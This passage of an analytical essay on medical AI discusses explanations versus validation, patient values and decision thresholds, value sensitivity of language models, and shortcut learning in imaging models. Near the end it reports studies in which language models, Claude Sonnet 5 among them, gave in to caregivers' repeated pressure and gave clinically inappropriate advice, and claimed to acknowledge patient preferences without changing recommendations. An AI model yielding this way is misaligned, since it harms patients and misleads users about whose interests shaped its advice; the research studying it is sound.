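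The woman may next ask what the model detected, which is harder to answer. A high score might come from a small tumour that the radiologist missed, or from healthy tissue in which cancer is more likely to develop later. The first would be a reason for another scan now, and the second for closer monitoring over the years. Separate, well-tested predictions for the next few months and for later years could distinguish these cases without naming any feature. A single five-year figure, even if perfectly calibrated, would leave out this distinction, which is important to her decision.

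In each of these examples, a better-designed test could take the place of a shared concept. This supports the view that prediction can be enough, but it makes "well-tested" a demanding standard, which an AUROC and an overall calibration check would not meet.

### What a shared decision adds

Holm accepts that validation may sometimes justify relying on a model, but argues that it is not enough for shared decision-making. In an example Holm takes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor knows that the system is very accurate, but cannot tell her why it predicts better results from this operation than from the alternatives. Holm concludes that the doctor cannot give her the information that shared decision-making requires.

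The example is persuasive, but the woman in it learns neither the reasons for the ranking nor how much better the operation is likely to be. Suppose the doctor could tell her that cancer returns in 4 of 100 similar women after this operation and in 6 of 100 after a smaller one. She could then decide whether the difference was worth the loss of both breasts, even though neither she nor her doctor would know how the system arrived at the figures. The objection is therefore much stronger against systems that recommend a treatment than against those that give a reliable probability for each option.

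Gerdes (2025), in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, takes a middle position, arguing that rigorous validation and explanations suited to the context can together support the autonomy of both patient and physician. The explanations are post hoc, produced by another method after the model has given its answer. Gerdes admits that they are incomplete and proposes to compensate with tests on past and future patients, to a standard comparable to randomised controlled trials. One reason for also requiring explanations is the danger of double paternalism, in which the physician follows a system that nobody can understand and the patient then follows the physician.

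This compromise depends on the explanations being useful. If the tests supply all the justification, explanations must serve some other purpose, such as helping the physician notice when the model is wrong about a particular case. Some critics think explanations make physicians less likely to notice such errors.

### The danger of false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned in 2021 that current methods offered false hope of explaining individual outputs to clinicians. Holm explains that a heat map does not identify the feature it highlights, so clinicians have to infer it. People tend to confirm what they already think, so clinicians are likely to assume that the model responded to the same feature they would have. A surgeon who sees a bright patch at the edge of a knee joint may think the model detected a bone spur when it was responding to the texture of the bone beneath.

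The maps may not even mark the right area. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study of chest X-rays covering ten common conditions, in which seven heat-map methods were worse than human experts at locating the signs of disease. The result is hard to interpret because a map that misses the disease may misrepresent what the model used, or it may correctly show that the model relied on other parts of the image.

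For these reasons, Ghassemi and colleagues wanted clinicians to rely on thorough validation in diverse populations and on evidence that the system improves patients' health. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. A developer can look for a recurring shortcut across thousands of heat maps, which a doctor with only one patient's map cannot do.

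*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply in the *Hastings Center Report*, grants that such explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that they can still help clinicians understand a system well enough to use it, justify their decisions and make fewer mistakes. At least the last of these claims can be tested experimentally.

### What happened in the trials

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation, with both lay people and doctors. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI model, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone who had help saw the model's prediction and its confidence.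 Some also saw a heat map, others similar images with the same label, and others a written explanation.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
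| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong, so none helped them catch its errors. Written explanations still had the best overall result because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects in the table held for a less accurate model, written explanations would beat predictions alone as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

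That calculation treats all errors alike, but a patient might not, because a missed melanoma can kill while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The overall differences between the kinds of explanation could also be due to chance. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.035).

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They had to name the disease in each photograph without a list to choose from, and before they saw the AI's suggestions, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The suggestions raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

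At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. Doctors who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose, so a wrong suggestion will often replace one wrong answer with another. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that expertise has some effect. But when the physicians saw the AI's suggestion and a written explanation before forming their own view, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

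HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a report on the published version of the study, says that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and by about 18 with a written explanation. But the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4-point advantage. Written explanations also had a benefit that matters for talking to patients, because physicians who read them were better at judging how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

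A trial with brain scans gave more support to explanations. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull in three sessions, one without AI, one with an AI prediction, and one with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that 50 of them were expert radiologists and 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice, and the annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice.

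Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. With that advice, a reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. This improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations. It is evidence that patients can benefit when doctors see what a model has marked, but because it was measured only in cases where the AI was right, it is not evidence that the marks help doctors catch a wrong output.

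The annotations marked a location on the scan without describing it in clinical concepts. That may have been enough for this task, because a reader could look at the marked area and check whether it showed a bleed. If a breast cancer risk score came with a mark on an apparently normal mammogram, the radiologist would have much less to check.

Heat maps on mammograms have had worse results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with these maps. It reports that AI can make an error more persuasive. Pesapane and colleagues suspect that overreliance also contributed to the failure of older computer-aided detection systems for mammography, which people usually blame on technical limitations. Gerdes describes another mammography study in which readers at every level of experience sometimes followed incorrect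 AI predictions, though the most experienced overruled them more often.

That last result is a problem for anyone who relies on doctors to catch the errors that testing misses. Radiologists gain experience by reading images, and Gerdes notes that under European guidelines, breast radiologists should read at least 1,000 mammograms a year to maintain their skill. If AI takes over the simple cases, radiologists will see fewer of the normal variations against which an abnormality stands out.

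Sometimes a prediction alone brings a large benefit. In a small study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate, without an explanation, reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7.

### Whether these trials tested shared concepts

Someone who thinks concepts must come first can accept all these results. A heat map, an annotation and a similar image do not express a clinical concept, so their failures are weak evidence of what would happen if a model and a doctor shared one.

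The written explanations in the dermatology study did not describe how the model had reached its answer, although they look like a better test because they referred to clinical signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders. One model made the diagnosis, and a second, OpenAI's GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. In one case, the first model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. The explanations used the same vocabulary as doctors, but nothing in the arrangement ensured that the named signs had played any part in the diagnosis.

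HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, a summary of an article by Babic and colleagues, distinguishes explainable systems from interpretable ones. An explainable system adds a simpler function that approximates an opaque model, but the opaque model still makes the decisions. An interpretable system makes its decisions with a function that people can follow. Most arguments about false reassurance concern explainable systems. If a knee model had to calculate its grade from its own estimates of bone spurs and joint space, a surgeon who saw no spurs where the model reported large ones would have a specific reason to doubt the grade.

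This reply fairly answers an objection, but it does not show that doctors would catch more errors with such a model, and there is some reason to doubt that they always would. Xu and colleagues suggest that when an explanation mentions an irregular border, people may reinterpret an ambiguous image to fit it. That could happen just as easily if the model had used the border. The eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) is somewhat encouraging because it found that explanations resembling a dermatologist's improved accuracy. But accuracy can also improve because people accept more correct advice, as it did for the lay people who read written explanations, so a fair test would have to report separately the cases in which the model was wrong.

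It would also have to include patients. The lay people in the dermatology study judged photographs of strangers' skin, and the doctors in these trials named diseases, looked for bleeding or estimated dates. A doctor who understands how far to trust a prediction may be better at discussing it with the patient, but these experiments did not include such discussions.

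## The case for putting patient values in from the start

People who want agreement on concepts and people who trust a well-tested prediction can both wait to consider the patient's values until the model has produced its output. Other writers think that is too late, because any recommendation already depends on weighing some outcomes against others. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made this argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that helped doctors choose cancer treatments. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre had trained it. For each patient, it sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without signs of cancer.

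McDougall objected that the ranking served a single aim for every patient, a longer life. Someone with an incurable cancer may prefer comfort to a few more months of life on chemotherapy. The doctor could look up each treatment's side effects, but these did not determine the order of the list. The colours could also suggest that the program had found the right answer, when it had applied one particular set of priorities. Doctor and patient could still discuss the list, but McDougall thought this would leave the patient reacting to an order that her own values had not shaped. McDougall called instead for "value-flexible" AI, in which each patient's values drive the ranking.

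The formula for scoring treatment options combines probabilities with the patient's values, which supports part of this argument. Unless one treatment is better in every respect, probabilities alone cannot rank the treatments, so if the patient does not supply the values, the developer has supplied them for her.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that Watson only gave advice, and that the doctor and patient still made the decision. Di Nucci also thought machine learning was better placed than overworked oncologists to consider each patient's preferences, but worried that if the program mixed those preferences into its calculations, its advice might become opaque and stop being purely medical, and doctors could not responsibly base a shared decision on it.

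The worry is serious. If a program ranked surgery second, the doctor could not tell whether the evidence for surgery was weak or the patient had said she was afraid of hospitals. But Watson's ranking had the same fault, because it combined evidence with a preference for longer survival. A program could avoid the problem by showing the probabilities and the values separately, so that the doctor could change the values and see how the ranking changed.

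Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed measuring Watson's effect on patients' autonomy by value-congruence, which is how well a patient's choice matches what she says matters to her. Researchers who study decision aids already use this measure. If patients made less congruent choices when their doctors used Watson, that would be evidence for McDougall's fear.

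### Who sets the threshold

Models that read images also bear on such choices, though this may be less obvious than with models that rank treatments. An image-reading model usually outputs a probability of disease, which a breast screening programme must use to decide whether to call a woman back for more tests. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argued in 2022 that developers should not build a single decision threshold into the software for everyone. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms, and women differ in how much they mind each mistake.

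Decision theory gives the threshold that suits a particular woman. Let *p* be the probability that she has cancer. *C*FP is the cost to her of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to be called back without cancer than to be left alone. *C*FN is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to be left alone with cancer than to be called back. Recalling her is a mistake only if she has no cancer, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*FP. Leaving her alone is a mistake only if she has cancer, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*FN. Recall is the better choice when

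*p* × *C*FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*FP

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*FP / (*C*FP + *C*FN)

Suppose two women each receive a score of 5%. One considers a missed cancer 50 times worse than a false alarm, and the other considers it 10 times worse. Only these ratios matter, so the table sets the harm of a false alarm at 1.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of recall | Expected cost of no recall | Better choice |
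| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1/51, about 2% | 0.95 | 2.5 | Recall |
| 10 | 1/11, about 9% | 0.95 | 0.5 | No recall |

The same image and score should therefore lead to different actions for the two women. Software with a fixed threshold would serve one of them badly, because it would call both back if the threshold were 3% and neither if it were 7%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a treatment threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is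 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

Thresholds that sound sensible can look strange after this conversion. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), which reports on the argument made by Birch, Creel and their co-authors, suggests that a treatment-averse patient might want a threshold of 90% or higher. That would mean she considers a false alarm at least nine times worse than a missed cancer. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer who asks patients to pick a percentage may get answers that do not reflect what the patients want.

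Developers can also weigh missed cancers against false alarms to see whom a change of threshold would help. In an invented example, a threshold of 9% recalls 40 women, of whom 10 have cancer. Lowering it to 2% recalls 140, of whom 14 have cancer. The lower threshold therefore finds 4 more cancers and causes 96 more false alarms. For women who consider a missed cancer 50 times worse than a false alarm, the extra false alarms are about as bad as 2 missed cancers, so the change is worthwhile. For women who consider it 10 times worse, the extra false alarms are about as bad as 10 missed cancers, so the change does more harm than good. Decision curve analysis extends this comparison by plotting a model's benefit, minus its weighted false alarms, across a range of thresholds.

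This formula, like the one for scoring treatments, contains no image findings, so the argument about thresholds doesn't support requiring models to share clinicians' concepts. But a personal threshold cannot make a score reliable if the score is poorly calibrated or based on a shortcut.

### Dividing the work between model, clinician and patient

Birch and the other three authors compared six ways of using an AI model in breast screening.

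| What the model produces | What the clinician does | Do the patient's values count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation that fits her values | Yes |
| A recommendation that fits her values | Reads the image and accepts or overrules it | Yes |
| A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing her values | No |
| A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Reads the image and accepts or overrules it | No |
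| A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nothing | No |
| A recommendation that fits her values | Nothing | Yes |

They favoured the two arrangements that use the patient's values and keep a clinician involved. They wanted to keep the clinician partly because of public opinion. A large Dutch study had found that the general population did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Their own survey of American patient-advocacy groups found that most respondents accepted some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader. Most also disliked the idea of a doctor or program hiding uncertainty about their scan, or dealing with it without considering their preferences. These findings are evidence about what patients find acceptable, but they do not show that patients would choose better under either arrangement.

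Before screening, the clinic could give a woman a short questionnaire about her values, like those financial advisers use to measure a client's attitude to risk. One question might be whether she would risk surgical complications from treating a harmless tumour to avoid missing a dangerous one. Birch and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties. The wording of a question can influence the answer, and a woman who usually dislikes false alarms may feel differently on this occasion. Some women will have no preference or will not want to state one, so the software still needs a default threshold, and choosing it is another value judgement.

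Many patients have also never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm. A woman may consider a miss 50 times worse than a false alarm because she assumes that any cancer left alone would kill her. After learning about overdiagnosis, she may consider a miss only 10 times worse, which raises her threshold from 2% to 9% even though she still cares about the same things. Clinics that collect patients' values at the start therefore still have to make sure patients understand the options.

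Decision analysts have more precise methods than questionnaires for measuring what patients value. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. In the standard gamble, an interviewer asks someone to choose between living with a health problem for certain and taking a gamble that would either restore normal health or kill her. The interviewer varies the odds until she has no preference. If a woman with a painful knee would accept at most a 5% risk of death to be rid of the pain, her present state has a value of 0.95 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (normal health). Such interviews take a long time, and the answers still depend on how the interviewer presents the choice. Researchers therefore often use averages from population surveys, which may differ greatly from an individual patient's values.

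### Values inside the findings

In the breast screening example, values came in when someone turned a probability into an action. In a stronger version of the argument, the clinical concepts already contain values. A knee reaches Kellgren–Lawrence grade 2 only if a reader calls its bone spurs "definite". No fact about bones fixes the point at which a possible spur becomes definite, and readers differ over where it lies. Readers who set a low threshold will diagnose osteoarthritis in more people, some of whom will worry about a joint that would never have troubled them. A high threshold means some people with early disease get no diagnosis or advice, so choosing a threshold requires deciding which mistake is worse.

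Yu and colleagues describe similar judgements in laboratory medicine. Doctors diagnose growth hormone deficiency partly with a test that stimulates the body to release the hormone. In the United States a peak above 10 counts as normal, while in many other countries 7 is enough, so a boy with a peak of 8 may count as deficient in one country and healthy in another. In kidney medicine, accuracy and fairness conflicted. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting estimates of kidney function for Black patients. The adjustment was meant to bring the estimates closer to the reference measurement, but critics objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended an equation without race, to balance accuracy with equity.

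The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Their job, as Stanford University lecture slides summarise his view, is to assign probabilities. A knee model could follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting that a spur is 2 millimetres long, or that there is a 60% chance that expert readers would call it definite. The doctor and patient could then decide what to do.

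Much of this reply is right in practice. A program that reports "no spur" whenever the probability is below 50% gives the same output for 5% and 45%, so a patient who would want to act at 20% can't tell whether her probability is that high. If the program reports the probability instead, she can apply her own threshold.

Some value judgements remain even then. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct. The 60% also depends on where expert readers drew the line between possible and definite spurs when they labelled the training images. And somebody chose to have the model detect spurs when it could have predicted the patient's pain.

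These judgements matter to the argument for agreeing on concepts first, because a model that agrees perfectly with clinicians about what counts as a definite spur also reproduces their view of which mistakes are worse. Patients were probably not consulted about that view and may not share it.

But it is better for findings to have a public definition that is the same for everyone, and for the threshold for action to vary with each patient's values. If the size at which a spur counted as definite depended on how much a woman feared surgery, her doctor could not compare her X-ray with last year's or apply trial results to her. Patients as a group could have a say in the definition, and each patient could help set her own threshold.

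Passing on probabilities has limits too. In *Medical AI, inductive risk and the communication of uncertainty*, Birch considers people with brain injuries who do not respond to commands, although their brain activity suggests that they understand them. Machine learning can detect this state from electrical recordings of the brain, but many of the positive results are false. Birch argues that just telling the family how often positive results are false is not enough, because the information may confuse them. Someone still has to help the family understand what the number means for their decision.

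### Labels for language models

A language model that gives medical advice usually presents no probability or threshold that a patient could adjust. It writes a recommendation with the trade-offs already made. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a proposal published in 2026 by a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School. The proposal would make these trade-offs visible by giving each AI tool a "Values In the Model" label, similar to a nutrition label on food.

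One of the group's examples is a 60-year-old man with back pain. A hospital that charges for every scan might use a system that recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious conditions. An insurer's system might recommend waiting and trying physical therapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, and the man couldn't tell from either whose interests shaped it. Testers would produce a label by giving each system a large set of cases in which values conflict and comparing its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. The label could then show that a system tends to recommend aggressive treatment, or that its answers resemble those of insurers more than those of patients.

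Such a label would describe what a model recommends by default. A patient also needs to know whether the recommendation will change when she explains what she wants. Basu (2026) tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with four language models and two patients, one having chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu presented each case either as it was or with one of 12 added sentences in which the patient expressed a preference, such as putting quality of life above length of life or wanting the safest option. Each model gave a recommendation and rated, from 1 to 5, how aggressive that recommendation was.

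Basu's sensitivity index is the change in this rating when a preference is added, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. For eight of the statements, Basu had also predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

| Model | Default rating | Average sensitivity index | Changes in the predicted direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
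| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

Every usable answer from every model included a statement that the patient's preference had been acknowledged, yet the ratings moved by only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range. Basu concludes that advice may hardly change even when it comes with a reassuring statement about the patient's values.

The contrast is less striking than it looks. The instructions told the models to take preferences into account explicitly, and "acknowledged" was a true-or-false field that the models filled in themselves. The index also sets a standard that no model could reach. A model with a default rating of 3 can move by at most 2 points, for an index of 0.5. Basu expected no particular change in aggressiveness for four of the 12 statements, which concerned matters such as how many options the patient wanted to hear, and including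 them probably lowered the average. It is also unclear how far preferences should move good advice, since some care for chest discomfort is necessary whatever the patient prefers.

The experiment was also very small, with only two cases and each question asked once. It relied on the models' ratings of their own advice, which no clinician checked. Newer models have since replaced all four. Basu tried six changes to the instructions on GPT-5.2, using one of the cases. The most successful, such as requiring the model to score each treatment against several criteria, raised the number of answers that shifted in the predicted direction from 4 to 5 out of 8.

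Chandak and colleagues found a similar gap between what models discussed and what they decided in a larger set of 50 dilemmas. The models' explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides, but most models gave the same recommendation nearly every time, even where the 25 physicians were divided. Four models gave respect for the patient's wishes a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. When the researchers rewrote cases to reverse the values at stake, three models changed 23% of their decisions, compared with under 9% when only the wording changed. So the models responded to values, though we can't tell from these figures how many of the other decisions should have changed.

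### Later tests

A patient who says she prefers "the safest option" has not specified how much safety is worth to her, so a model has to infer it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, removed this ambiguity by stating the cost ratio directly. They gave language models written descriptions of patients and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They used the threshold formula from the mammogram example to calculate each model's implied cost ratio from the probability at which it began to recommend emergency care. They then told the models that missing an emergency was, for example, ten times more serious than an unnecessary visit, and checked whether the implied ratio changed to match.

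GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, even with little step-by-step reasoning. Two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when their reasoning was switched off. Capable models can therefore apply a patient's or hospital's priorities to some extent, provided someone states them as a number.

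When no ratio was stated, the implied priorities varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. Yamin and colleagues think this helps explain why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. The model reportedly behind the service ranked patients by urgency very well, so much of the problem may have been the weight it gave to avoiding unnecessary hospital visits. The evidence is thin, because the test's 64 emergencies probably came from only four distinct cases, each written in 16 versions.

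Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, which makes a threshold calculated from the cost ratio unreliable. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose its threshold by testing the model on local cases that its clinicians have reviewed. This would correct for consistent errors in the probabilities, but the threshold would reflect the hospital's priorities unless the hospital repeated the testing for different cost ratios.

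Patients who consult a chatbot are more likely to describe their fears than to state a ratio. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) rewrote 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that surgeons may treat or leave under observation. They put each case in the patient's voice and added a statement of anxiety about either having treatment or going without it. Most recommendations stayed the same, and those that changed did not reliably follow the patient's concern. When patients were anxious about treatment, ChatGPT dropped its recommendation to treat in four cases but newly recommended treatment in five. Claude switched from recommending treatment to a non-committal answer in ten cases.

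Retelling cases in the first person, with no emotion or preference added, led Gemini to withdraw its recommendation to treat in seven cases and never led it to add one. So irrelevant changes in wording can affect advice at least as much as something the patient says about herself. Narayan and colleagues also report that the anxious statements moved the models away from the specialists' choice more often than towards it (18 cases against 10). An anxious patient might reasonably choose differently from a panel of specialists, so this criticism is weaker than it sounds. But anxiety is not a considered priority, and a good doctor would ask what was causing it.

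Models can also give in too easily to what users ask for. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a parent, pet owner or adult child asked a language model for advice on someone else's care. In some, the caregiver kept asking for an option that clinical guidance showed to be worse. Among cases that the models had first answered appropriately, conversations with these repeated requests ended in inappropriate advice 10 to 51 percentage points more often than conversations with neutral follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases in its first reply to such a request, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth. Another language model judged the answers, although two medical trainees checked a sample of 60 conversations.

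The size of these changes need not conflict with Basu's results, because Basu's patients stated a general priority once, whereas these caregivers pressed for a particular action over several turns. Giving in to such pressure does not respect anyone's values in the sense McDougall intended, since the choice was not between reasonable options. In a subset of cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues found that the pressure had a similar effect whether it came from the patient or her adult child. When the adult child asked, the models often gave advice without suggesting that anyone find out what the patient wanted.

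## Do diagnostic models rely on features that clinicians would reject?

A threshold that reflects a patient's values helps her only if the probability she compares it with is right. A model that relies on a shortcut can give wrong probabilities for whole groups of patients and still pass its tests, because the shortcut also works on the test images. Researchers have documented many such cases, including one involving the knee.

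### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple neural networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoids refried beans or beer, which should be impossible. They used more than 25,000 images, according to Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer — They Don't*. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the dataset on which Tiulpin and colleagues tested their grading model. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

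Hill and colleagues traced these results to several confounding variables. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and the markers that identify a clinic. If people at one clinic drink less beer than people at another, for example, anything in the image that reveals the clinic will help predict who avoids beer. The researchers had little success removing such clues. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when they removed clues to the machine's manufacturer or the site, the networks used other patterns. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

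The implications for models that grade knees are less clear. Hill and colleagues point out that a network that can learn a variable like beer drinking does not necessarily use it when trained for another task. Beer leaves no known sign in the joint, so the networks in the study had little to learn from except incidental patterns, whereas a network trained on grades can also learn from bone spurs and joint space. But the study shows that the most widely used knee images contain plenty of incidental patterns, and that a score well above chance does not prove that a model has found anything medical.

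### Recognising the hospital

Earlier studies had found models using such patterns for real diagnoses. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of Mount Sinai Hospital's images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana University's network. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

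Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the network did better on the mixture of images by telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have scored 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

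Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates on purpose. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems and the same total number of pneumonia cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
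| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the pattern is the same whichever training hospital had more pneumonia.

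Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed only later that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

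The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a detector of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). The detector's 408 images of infected patients came from scientific articles and websites, and its images of uninfected people came from the NIH. It did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*,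 likewise found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

The detector relied partly on the letters and tokens that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, and these markers looked different in the two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between the X-rays of an infected patient and an uninfected one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold.

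DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing a model at another hospital, known as external validation, may not reveal a shortcut that works there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from either source. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will beat chance at both without detecting any sign of disease. The patient's position in the image was another clue that worked in both sources. They concluded that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Performance fell by half at the new hospitals, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts, so the conclusion is plausible but not established.

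### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain shows on later X-rays, so a model can use it as a shortcut for identifying the condition, and this shortcut is likely to work in almost any hospital. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model with an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lung. In the test set, 80% of the patients with the condition had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for them and 0.77 for those without one. The model therefore performed worse on the patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

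A radiologist looked through a diagnostic model's errors, noticed how many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and discovered that the model was relying on drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that performance also fell on two large chest X-ray datasets when the researchers excluded images with drains.

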